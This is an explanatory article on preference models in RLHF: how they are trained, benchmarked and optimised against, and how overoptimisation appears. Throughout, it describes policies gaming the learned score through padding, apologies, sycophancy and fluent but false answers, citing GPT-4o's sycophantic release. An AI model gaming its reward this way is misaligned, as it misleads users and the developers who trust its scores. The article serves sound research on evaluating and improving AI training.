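# Preference models as both evaluator and training objective in AI assistant development

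## What a preference model is, and the two jobs it is given

A preference model is a language model trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. It takes a prompt and one answer and outputs a single number, the score, which should be higher the more likely people are to choose that answer over others. Much of the technical literature calls it a reward model, because the score commonly serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that shifts a system towards behaviour that earned more reward.

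Developers of AI assistants use a preference model's score for two jobs, measuring an assistant and training it to score higher. These jobs conflict because training can raise the score without improving the answers, and the score is then a poor measure of that assistant.

The method is older than chat assistants. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. A person watched two short clips of behaviour and picked the better one. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used it in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* to train a model that summarises Reddit posts, and it was later used to train general assistants.

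### From choices to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the common recipe, as OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT. OpenAI started from GPT-3, a model built to predict the next word of internet text, which followed instructions unreliably. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them on some 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers at a time on 33,000 prompts (a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs), and OpenAI trained a preference model on the pairs. Finally, the imitation-trained model answered 31,000 unlabeled prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to raise the scores the preference model gave its answers. The model being trained in this last step is called the policy.

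*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's version, which omits the written model answers. Crowdworkers chatted with an assistant that offered two replies at every turn, and they picked one. In the first batch, they picked the more helpful reply in 44,000 comparisons, and in another 42,000 they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply.

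One reason to ask people for comparisons rather than marks out of ten is that Ziegler and colleagues found in early trials that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers, and that comparisons were almost as useful as numerical scores on synthetic tasks.

Mechanically, a preference model is a language model whose final layer puts out one number where it used to put out probabilities for the next word. Training shows it a pair of answers along with the human choice, and computes a loss:

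loss = log(1 + exp(r(worse) − r(better)))

Here r is the score. If both answers score the same, the loss is 0.69. The loss is about 0.05 if the preferred answer scores three points higher than the rejected one, and about 3.05 if it scores three points lower. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss, which raises the scores of preferred answers and lowers those of rejected ones.

Behind the loss stands an assumption about how people choose, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It gives every option a hidden strength and derives the chance that one beats another from the gap between them:

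P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If answer A scores 3 and answer B scores 2, then r(B) − r(A) is −1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/(1 + 0.37) is about 0.73. The preference model predicts that people will choose A over B about 73 times in 100.

The Elo rating system in chess has used the same idea for decades. The gap between two players' ratings gives the expected result of a game between them, and a 100-point lead corresponds to a 64% win rate. Elo uses powers of ten and divides the gap by 400, so one point of preference-model score equals 400/ln(10), or about 174 Elo points.

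| Score difference | Predicted win rate | Elo difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 87 |
| 1 | 73% | 174 |
| 2 | 88% | 347 |
| 3 | 95% | 521 |

Only the differences between scores matter, because adding ten to every score changes neither the loss nor any predicted win rate. A score of 4.2 therefore means nothing in isolation, and developers choose the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues set it at the average score of the human-written answers. The loss also compares only answers to the same prompt, so nothing in training ties the score of a poem to the score of a tax calculation.

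The scale also measures how often people prefer an answer, not how much they prefer it. Bai and colleagues let workers mark the strength of each preference, but they dropped the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally. An answer that nearly everyone likes slightly better will therefore get a larger lead than one that a bare majority badly needs.

### Training the policy to raise the score

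The obvious way to use the score is to let the policy write an answer, score it, and make high-scoring answers more probable. Left unchecked, this can take the policy a long way from ordinary text, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting. In the form that Stiennon and colleagues use, the quantity to maximise for a prompt x and an answer y is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

The first term is the preference model's score for the whole answer. In the second, π(y|x) is the probability the policy now gives that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability the starting policy gave it. The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the starting policy. If the starting policy would have written an answer one time in a million and the present policy writes it one time in a thousand, the ratio is 1,000 and its natural logarithm is about 6.9. With β at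 0.02 (a figure chosen for illustration), the answer loses 0.14 points. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained policy's answers have moved from those of the starting policy. It is measured in nats and is zero if nothing has changed.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps the answers similar to those the preference model saw in training, where its scores have some basis. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, since their labellers judged only style.

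The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves but does not correct the score, and its effect varies a great deal. Bai and colleagues set the coefficient at 0.001, and the KL divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was typically less than a tenth of a point, a difference equivalent to a 52.5% win rate. They thought the penalty might be wholly unnecessary. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that it had much the same effect on quality as stopping training earlier, though they warn that this could depend on their settings.

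### Best-of-n: optimising without training

The simplest way to get higher scores from a preference model is to sample n answers to the same prompt from an unchanged language model, score them all, and keep the one with the highest score. This is best-of-n, also known as rejection sampling or reranking. It is simpler than reinforcement learning, but it takes more computation at the time of use, because the model must generate n answers for each one it delivers.

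Although no weight in the model changes, the answers that come out follow a different distribution from the answers that went in, and its distance from the original has an exact formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL distance is zero at n = 1 and 1.8 nats at n = 16, the number Bai and colleagues mostly used while gathering comparisons. It is 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and about 10 at n = 60,000, the largest number Gao and colleagues used. The distance grows slowly because each doubling of n adds at most about 0.7 nats. Reinforcement learning covers far more distance, but Gao and colleagues caution against using KL to compare the two methods, because reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL distance to reach the same gain.

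Best-of-n combines both jobs in a single step. Scoring sixteen answers measures them, and keeping only the highest-scoring one optimises for the score. The chosen answer's score is then no longer a neutral measurement, because the answer was chosen for its high score.

### One score, two jobs

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, described both uses before Anthropic had published an assistant trained this way. They proposed using preference models to sort or discard finished answers and, more powerfully, to supply the reward for reinforcement learning. They argued that models that have great difficulty learning to recognise good outcomes will also have difficulty learning to produce them. That is plausible, but it does not follow that a preference model which recognises good answers among ordinary samples will still do so among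 the answers of a policy trained to maximise its scores.

Askell and colleagues' own filtering experiment gave some cause for caution. They trained preference models to tell correct Python functions from incorrect ones, sampled 100 attempts at each test function, and used software tests to measure how often the top-ranked attempt among k was correct. If the ranking were sound, increasing k should never make the top pick less likely to be correct, but in some cases it did. They call this a robustness failure, and it occurred when the scores were used only to select samples, with no policy trained against them.

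There is still a good case for using the score as a measure, because the alternatives were poor. Research on summarisation had long relied on ROUGE, which measures the overlap in wording between a summary and a human-written reference. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with their labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from imitation-trained models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from policies trained with human feedback. On the latter summaries, their preference models agreed with the labellers 62% of the time.

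Developers use preference models for small decisions as well as large ones. Ouyang and colleagues used the model's score to choose the final versions of their imitation-trained model and of the rival models in their comparison. They also used it to decide which of two authors had written the best introductory text for steering GPT-3. For their main results, though, they relied on people, who preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons.

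A preference model's success at measuring is also used to justify training on its scores. Bai and colleagues checked whether predicted win rates matched actual ones, a property known as calibration. They took the good match as grounds for trusting the score as a reward, so long as scores stay within the range they had checked. They add that there is no good reason to use the raw score as the reward, and that they did so because earlier work had. A calibrated score predicts choices between answers, but this doesn't establish that its average is the right thing to maximise. As they suggest, one might prefer to punish bad answers more heavily.

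### Overfitting and overoptimisation

Overoptimisation resembles overfitting, so it is easy to choose the wrong remedy. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes the two. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task, judged by the same metric. In overoptimisation, the model improves on the metric, even on new examples, but the metric does not quite match the goal.

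Preference models can favor longer text than readers do. Stiennon and colleagues had people edit summaries to improve them, and looked at the edits that also made the summary shorter. Human judges preferred the improved version 76% of the time, while the larger preference model in the study preferred it only 63% of the time. A policy trained on such a score can raise its score by writing more than readers want, and it will do so even on prompts it wasn't trained on. Because its score rises on those prompts too, the standard check for overfitting, which uses prompts kept out of training, would not detect the problem.

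Experiments on the problem therefore track two scores. The proxy score comes from the preference model, and the policy is trained to raise it. The gold score comes from the judge treated as correct in the experiment, either people or a larger fixed model. Overoptimisation is training past the point where the gold score starts to fall while the proxy score keeps rising, a pattern that Gao and colleagues measured in detail. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

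Lambert regards overoptimisation as unavoidable wherever the reward is a learned model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) makes the milder claim that performance can plateau or degrade past a certain KL budget, and that the useful budget grows with the logarithm of the number of human comparisons. On either view, the preference model is imperfect, and the practical question is how hard to optimise against it.

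The two failures can also occur together. A preference model may overfit its own comparisons, and the policy may then exploit the resulting errors. A second preference model trained on other data can expose these errors, but not a bias toward longer responses that both models learned from the same labellers.

### How the two jobs become linked

Training a policy on a preference model's scores directly links the model's roles as training objective and evaluator. After that training, a high score from the same model shows that the optimisation worked, but it is much weaker evidence that the answers improved.

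Selection has the same effect, though it is less noticeable. A developer who trains twenty candidates by some unrelated method and releases the one with the highest score has run a best-of-20 over whole models. The winner's score is inflated even though none of the candidates trained on the score.

Retraining lets the policy influence the preference model in turn. As the policy moves away from the answers that the preference model learned from, developers collect new comparisons of the policy's current answers and train the preference model again. Bai and colleagues did this roughly every week. Retraining improves the preference model on the answers it now has to score, but it also means that the measure changes along with the policy it measures. The same data can be used for both evaluation and training. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to compare the current policy with the original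 one to track progress, then added those judgements to the preference model's training set.

Replacing the preference model with human evaluators does not by itself make evaluation independent of training. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a policy with the same pool of labellers whose choices had trained it. Their summarisers had learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and the labellers liked the result, possibly because some of them checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. Their approval showed that the policy had learned their preferences, but not whether those preferences favoured good summaries.

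A shared judge similarly links one organisation's training to another's benchmark, even if the two have never been in contact. Many benchmarks now use an LLM judge, a general language model prompted or trained to grade or compare answers. If a developer trains a model on verdicts from the same judge, or from a closely related one, the benchmark result will also reflect whatever the trained model has learned about which answers that judge rates highly.

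The last route is through users' approval. A developer can train on approval, such as thumbs-up ratings, and can also use an A/B test to decide whether to launch a model, giving the new model to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with reactions to the old one. The test is not independent of the training if both reward the same approval, even though it involves real people and no preference model. If users approve of sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering them at the expense of accuracy or their interests, that approval could both produce it in training and help it pass the test. Lambert cites OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 as an example of extreme sycophancy in a released product.

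## How well a preference model measures answers before anything is trained on it

The simplest measure of a preference model is its pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which it gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. Random guessing gets 50%, and even a perfect model would score below 100% because people disagree about which answer is better.

Suppose 70 of every 100 people would choose answer A over answer B, and the test set records the choice of one person picked at random. A preference model that always ranks A first will be right on 70% of such pairs, and no model can do better without knowing who is choosing. Two people picked at random will agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so a model that has learned the majority view can predict a person's choices better than another person's choices do. An accuracy of 70% is therefore hard to interpret without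 knowing how often raters agree, since it could come from a mediocre model on easy pairs or an ideal one on contested pairs.

Calibration handles disagreement better. If 70 of 100 people choose answer A over answer B, a calibrated preference model scores A 0.85 points higher, which implies a 70% win rate, and the 30 people who chose B don't count against it. But calibration is a weak test on its own. A model that gives every answer the same score predicts 50% for every pair, and if the order within pairs is random, that prediction is perfectly calibrated but useless. A 70% win rate also doesn't show whether everyone is torn between the answers or 30% of people firmly prefer the other one, and it applies only to the kind of people who supplied the comparisons.

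### Anthropic's measurements in 2022

Bai and colleagues reported all three quantities for Anthropic's early preference models. On about 320 held-out comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues described as poor compared with similar projects. The largest preference model's choices matched the researchers' slightly more often than the crowdworkers' choices did, as expected of a model that averages out individual quirks.

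Anthropic selected its crowdworkers for the quality of their writing, not for how well their judgments agreed with anyone else's. It told them that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred answers with links that didn't work. A preference model that predicted these workers' choices perfectly would therefore give high scores to answers with invented links.

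To test calibration, Bai and colleagues plotted accuracy against the gap between the two answers' scores and compared the result with the accuracy predicted by the Bradley–Terry formula. Preference models trained only on helpfulness comparisons matched the prediction closely. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident, meaning that people chose the higher-scoring answer a little more often than the gap implied. Both results apply to answers like those in the training data.

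When Bai and colleagues tested the preference model only on pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold, its accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They give three reasons: good answers are harder to tell apart, the training data contains few of them, and two answers that both score highly will usually have similar scores. The last of these would lower accuracy even for an ideal preference model, so the fall doesn't prove a defect. It is still a problem for training on the score, because training moves the policy towards high-scoring answers, where the score is least reliable at identifying the better of two answers. The researchers therefore expected diminishing returns from further training once a policy scored highly enough.

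They also wanted a standard other than their own crowdworkers' judgments, so they used a set of comparisons that Anthropic had written earlier to test for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The preference model chose correctly in 86% of them. The developers of Google's PaLM model had reported a mean human score of 75% on the same set.

Bai and colleagues single out three errors that the preference model made with high confidence. In each, it scored a thorough, sophisticated-sounding but misleading answer much higher than an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst case, a user asks for help understanding how US presidential elections work. In the better answer, the assistant apologises for not knowing and suggests Google. In the other, it claims to have searched Google already, cites a government website and gives a fluent but incorrect explanation of the Electoral College. It puts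 the total number of electors at 270 and the number needed to win at 250, when there are 538 electors and a candidate needs 270.

Anthropic's researchers had written the bad answer by hand, while the preference models had trained only on text from language models, so the answer differed from their training data. Bai and colleagues take the result as a sign that the preference models are not adversarially robust, meaning that someone who looks for a bad answer with a high score can find one. There are only three errors, but all of them favour polish over honesty. They may not be errors of prediction. Plenty of people who don't know how many electors there are would also choose the fluent answer, and a preference model that predicted their choice would be working as intended. Better accuracy would not remove such a fault, because it lies in the choices that the model learns to predict.

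### Length, apologies and agreement

A preference model's biases can come from the people who compared the answers or from wrong inferences the model drew from their comparisons, and its bias toward longer answers seems to come from both. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, reports that users prefer longer answers and that preference models learn this preference. Stiennon and colleagues' preference model favoured length more than its human judges did. *On the Transformations across Reward Model, Parameter Update, and In-Context Prompt* (2024) lists lengthy output among the most common ways a policy can raise its score without serving people better. Many evaluators now correct their comparisons for length.

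*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a preference model that had inadvertently learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. An accuracy test may miss this kind of bias. If apologies happen to accompany the better answers in the training data, they probably also do so in test pairs from the same source, so favoring apologies raises the model's measured accuracy.

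Agreement with the user is harder to classify, because it is often right. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues gave people and preference models pairs of answers, one correcting a user's mistaken belief and the other convincingly endorsing it. Both chose the sycophantic answer over the correct one "a non-negligible fraction of the time". The researchers also optimised answers against the score of the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. Some forms of sycophancy increased, and they concluded that the model sometimes scores sycophantic answers above truthful ones.

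The obvious explanation is that people like to hear that they are right, and that preference models learn this from their comparisons. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this at Meta on three public sets of human comparisons: HH-RLHF, Anthropic's crowdworker data; Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models; and Community Alignment, with annotators from five countries. A language model graded 41,783 examples, labelling the user's claim with a category such as valid, invalid or contested, and rating each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The table gives, in percentage points, the share of pairs in which people chose the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

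| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is small, and in all three datasets the two answers most often agreed with the user equally. Much of the preference concerns claims that deserved agreement. Chatbot Arena is the worrying case because its voters favoured validation most strongly where a moral or interpersonal claim was invalid, while Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly the other way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the task, since an Arena voter picks a personal favourite, whereas an annotator in a study of values may judge more carefully. These findings all depend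 on a machine grader, though it matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 test items.

These figures weaken the claim that people generally reward flattery, but they don't show that preference models avoid rewarding it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when a dataset is full of valid claims, people can have good reasons to prefer answers that agree, and a model trained on those preferences can still learn that agreement in general earns a high score. The preference model would then be sycophantic even though people chose well in nearly every pair.

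### Whether accuracy predicts a better policy

Developers want to choose the preference model that will produce the best assistant. Training an assistant with each one is expensive, so they compare the models' accuracy on a benchmark instead. Researchers have started to check whether this accuracy predicts how good the resulting assistant will be.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested nine preference models directly by training a policy with each. They sampled 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts from one starting policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each preference model scored all the answers, and for every prompt its top-scoring answer became the "chosen" answer and another, drawn at random from its ranking, became the "rejected" one. They then trained nine copies of the starting policy, one on each preference model's pairs, with direct preference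 optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from fixed pairs without a reinforcement learning loop. They put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena for six days, alongside some untrained models for comparison, and collected 12,190 votes in total.

Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the untrained starting policy, though within the margin of error. The best gained 38 points, equivalent to winning about 55% of votes against the starting policy. Larger preference models did not reliably produce better policies, and the one with 340 billion parameters produced the lowest-ranked policy.

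Among the measures that Frick and colleagues tried, plain accuracy on human votes predicted these results best, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they judged each preference model mainly by its weakest categories of prompt, perhaps because a policy in training can exploit any weak area. Scores on RewardBench, then the standard benchmark, correlated negatively with the outcome. RewardBench may still separate good preference models from bad ones, even though it failed to rank these correctly, because the researchers had picked popular models that already scored high on it.

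The 0.77 is also uncertain, because it rests on nine data points and the usual 95% interval around it runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The votes used to measure accuracy, most of the training prompts and the final verdict all came from Chatbot Arena, so the result only covers how well agreement with Arena voters predicts success with them. The two winning preference models came from earlier work by the paper's first author. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that DPO on fixed pairs gives a policy less opportunity to exploit errors in the score than reinforcement learning does.

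Each preference model also ranked 20 well-known assistants, but how closely its ranking matched the human one had almost no correlation with the quality of the trained policy. The strongest preference model in the experiment ranked the assistants almost as people did (a rank correlation of 0.93), yet it agreed with individual votes only 67% of the time. Averaging over thousands of prompts cancels out a model's mistakes on single pairs, but training depends on its judgments of those pairs.

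Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the same gap for LLM judges. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with stored reference scores. The correlation over all answers was 0.47, which many developers would accept, but it fell to 0.27 within prompts, after subtracting each prompt's average. Picking the top-scoring answer of the four captured 21% of the improvement that always picking the best answer would bring over random choice. It found the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice.

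The difference arises because some prompts get better answers than others from every model. About four fifths of the variation in the reference scores lay between prompts and only a fifth between answers to the same prompt. A judge's scores can therefore correlate fairly well with the reference scores just by tracking which prompts got good answers, but that doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt. Ties made choosing harder still, because GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. Landesberg gives an example of four answers whose true qualities are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the expected quality of the pick is 0.74.

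Easy test cases inflate the overall correlation. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers to the test, it rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling similar answers apart. Recalibrating the scores raised the overall correlation by about 23%, averaged over five judges, but barely changed the quality of the picks, because rescaling does not reorder the answers. Stronger judges did better. GPT-5.2 reached a correlation of 0.70 within prompts and captured 69% of the possible gain. Asking the judge to compare two answers directly instead of scoring each one raised the captured gain from 21% to 61% on matched pairs, but in a smaller test with four answers per prompt and GPT-4.1-mini as judge, direct comparison did worse than scoring.

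These results are about prompted judges and carry over only partly to preference models. A preference model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, so its training targets the distinction that GPT-5 often missed, and its scores are fine-grained enough that ties are rare. Landesberg did no training, and his reference scores are a stand-in for quality. Still, his advice to test scorers by comparing answers of similar quality to the same prompt applies to both prompted judges and preference models.

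### Harder benchmarks and their limits

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests preference models on 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the model must give its highest score to the one right answer among four, so guessing scores 25%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. One group of prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", has several right answers. Every right answer should outscore every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right ones. A preference model that scores "red" far above "green" would train a policy to answer "red", and measuring accuracy on ordinary pairs of one right and one wrong answer would not reveal the problem.

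Scores on the benchmark predicted best-of-n results well, with a correlation of 0.87. Malik and colleagues had 113 preference models each choose the best of 16 answers from the same policy, on seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills.

The results were different for reinforcement learning, where Malik and colleagues trained the same policy with 17 of the preference models using PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm. Low benchmark scores roughly identified the worst preference models, but above that level, models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Some of the highest-scoring models barely helped. These had started from a different base model than the policy, or had learned from a different set of prompts than the policy trained on. Loosening the KL penalty did not close the gap. Malik and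 colleagues conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient for successful training, and they advise developers to use the top-scoring model's training recipe on their own base model instead of downloading that model.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), Wen and colleagues found only a weak positive correlation between a preference model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with it. Preference models with similar accuracy led to different policies. Their slides for the paper report that, on a fixed budget, a tester gains more by adding answers per prompt than by adding prompts.

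How much the choice of test answers matters is clearest in mathematics, where nobody disputes which answer is right. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, took 14 preference models and measured how far each one's score parted from the truth under best-of-n selection, with n up to 1,024. They plotted the proxy score and the gold score as selection grew stronger, and divided the area between the two curves by the area under the gold curve:

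γ = ∫|gold − proxy| / ∫gold

A γ of zero means that the two curves coincide. The measure predicted how well policies did after PPO, with an r² above 0.7 (r² is the square of the correlation, so the 0.87 of *RewardBench 2* corresponds to 0.76). But finding γ for one preference model took more than 500,000 scored answers, so Kim and colleagues looked for a cheap test that would track it. They tried 16 designs, four of which show the pattern:

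| Right answers in the test | Wrong answers in the test | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from a GPT-4 version without preference training | 0.03 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from the same GPT-4 version | 0.18 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| Three, from randomly chosen models | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

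The top row uses the same kind of pair as the mathematics part of the original RewardBench, and it predicts almost nothing. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens (word fragments) and the machine-written ones 407, so a preference model could identify the right solution by its style without checking the mathematics. The tests improved when right and wrong answers looked alike and came from many sources.

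However, the design that tracks γ best is not the best predictor of training results. One design with an r² near 0.9 for γ reached only 0.74 for results after PPO, while another exceeded 0.83. Kim and colleagues interpret this as Goodhart's law applying to the benchmarks themselves, and they recommend monitoring γ rather than treating it as a target. They also tested their approach outside mathematics, using nine preference models and best-of-16 selection. In coding, where software tests determine correctness, it predicted results better than either existing benchmark they compared it with. In safety, where a language model judged whether each response was a refusal, the rank correlation was above 0.6 but the r² was not statistically significant.

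## What happens to real quality when an assistant is trained on the score

A preference model's accuracy on a fixed set of answers doesn't show how far a developer can train a policy towards high scores before its answers stop improving. Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurement of this at OpenAI in 2022, and later work has largely built on their set-up.

### A measurement with a model in place of people

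Measuring how quality changes during optimisation takes a very large number of human judgements, because the effects are small and each curve needs many points. Gao and colleagues therefore used a preference model in place of human judges. This gold model had 6 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it on human comparisons for InstructGPT.

A policy with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of answers to InstructGPT prompts. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the answer it scored higher as the better one. The researchers trained proxies, preference models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised the policy against each proxy's score alone, using best-of-n with n up to 60,000 and reinforcement learning with PPO. The gold model scored the resulting answers.

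Overoptimisation set in with either method, and Gao and colleagues found that a simple formula describes each gold curve. Both formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R, the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β come from fitting the curves separately for each method and proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score climbs at first, and β sets how soon it turns down. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right near the start, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

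Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, where it equals α²/(4β) = 1.25. That distance corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which best-of-n reaches when n is about 1,400. At d = 5 the gain is zero, and beyond that the answers are worse than the starting policy's.

The decline is gentler under reinforcement learning. Its formula peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.4 (again for illustration), the gain peaks at 1.8 when d = 4.5, a KL divergence of 20 nats, and disappears at d = 12.2, or about 150 nats. Reinforcement learning loses its whole gain at about seven times the KL divergence of its peak, compared with four times for best-of-n.

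### What an evaluator would conclude from the proxy score

Gao and colleagues found that the proxy score grows roughly in proportion to d. If it grows by 1.5 for each unit of d, the best-of-n illustration looks like this:

| n | KL (nats) | Gain in proxy score | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.20 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 2.03 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.85 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
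| 60,000 | 10.0 | 4.74 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 7.50 | 0.00 |

An evaluator with only the proxy scores would conclude that the answers at n = 60,000 are far better than those at n = 100. The gap of 1.89 on the Bradley–Terry scale implies that people would prefer the n = 60,000 answers 87% of the time, but those answers are very slightly worse by the gold score.

At n = 16, well before the gold score peaks, the proxy score already overstates the improvement twofold. Optimising the proxy still raises the gold score at this point, so a preference model can fail as a measure of progress while it still works as a training objective.

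The proxy curve does not show where the gold score peaks either. In the illustration, it has no bend at n = 1,400. Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for the real proxy curves, so it is hard to infer the gold score from them.

These are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much noisier. Gao and colleagues show the best-of-n answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a small proxy to score them. At n = 10 the top answer was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it was a pompous definition of a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. The gold model is also a preference model with faults of its own, and it too scored the pothole above the sponge.

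### The same curve with human judges

Stiennon and colleagues had already found this pattern with human labellers in 2020. They trained summarising policies against an early version of their preference model, varying the KL penalty, and asked labellers to compare the results with summaries written by the Reddit posters. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with heavier optimisation, human approval fell further and further below what the preference model predicted. Eventually the score became anti-correlated with human preferences, so people tended to like higher-scoring summaries less.

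Small reductions in the penalty coefficient let the policies move much further from their starting point. A policy trained with a coefficient of 0.10 ended 3.8 nats away, compared with 9.4 nats at 0.07 and 19 nats at 0.05. The final policies used 0.05 and ended 14 to 18 nats away, while the researchers took their samples of overoptimised summaries from a policy at 250 nats.

Within those limits, training on the score brought large gains. Labellers preferred the final 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the Reddit authors' own in 61% of comparisons, compared with 43% for an imitation-trained model ten times its size. Some of the advantage arose because the human-feedback policies wrote longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered their win rates by about 5 percentage points.

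When Stiennon and colleagues used ROUGE, an older automatic metric, to pick the best of up to 2,048 summaries, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they used a preference model.

They also found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning produced summaries of similar quality at the same average proxy score, although reinforcement learning had moved the policy further from its starting point. Gao and colleagues saw much the same with their gold model. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the proxy and gold scores but reached a higher gold peak. The proxy score may therefore be a fairer way than KL divergence to measure how hard each method has optimised.

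### Why the gold score falls

Gao and colleagues explain their curves with a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, who in 2018 divided Goodhart's law into regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial effects.

The regressional effect comes from random error. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score X plus an independent error Z, and both follow a normal distribution. Among answers with a proxy score of c, the expected gold score is then a straight line in c. Its slope is the covariance of X and X + Z divided by the variance of X + Z. Since X and Z are independent, that covariance is simply the variance of X, which gives

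E[X | X + Z = c] = E[X] + (c − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the error variance is half the true variance, the last fraction is 1/1.5, or two thirds. With both averages at zero, an answer with a proxy score of 3 has an expected gold score of 2, and the remaining point is lucky error. An answer with a proxy score of 6 has an expected gold score of 4.

So two thirds of any proxy gain is real, however large the gain. Random error of this kind exaggerates progress, but because the fraction is always positive, the expected gold score still rises with the proxy score. In the illustration above, this error accounts for the gap between the proxy's slope of 1.5 and the gold curve's initial slope of 1.

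Causal effects arise when the proxy rewards something that accompanies quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, so a preference model may learn to reward length, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. Gao and colleagues expect this effect to look much like the regressional effect in their data.

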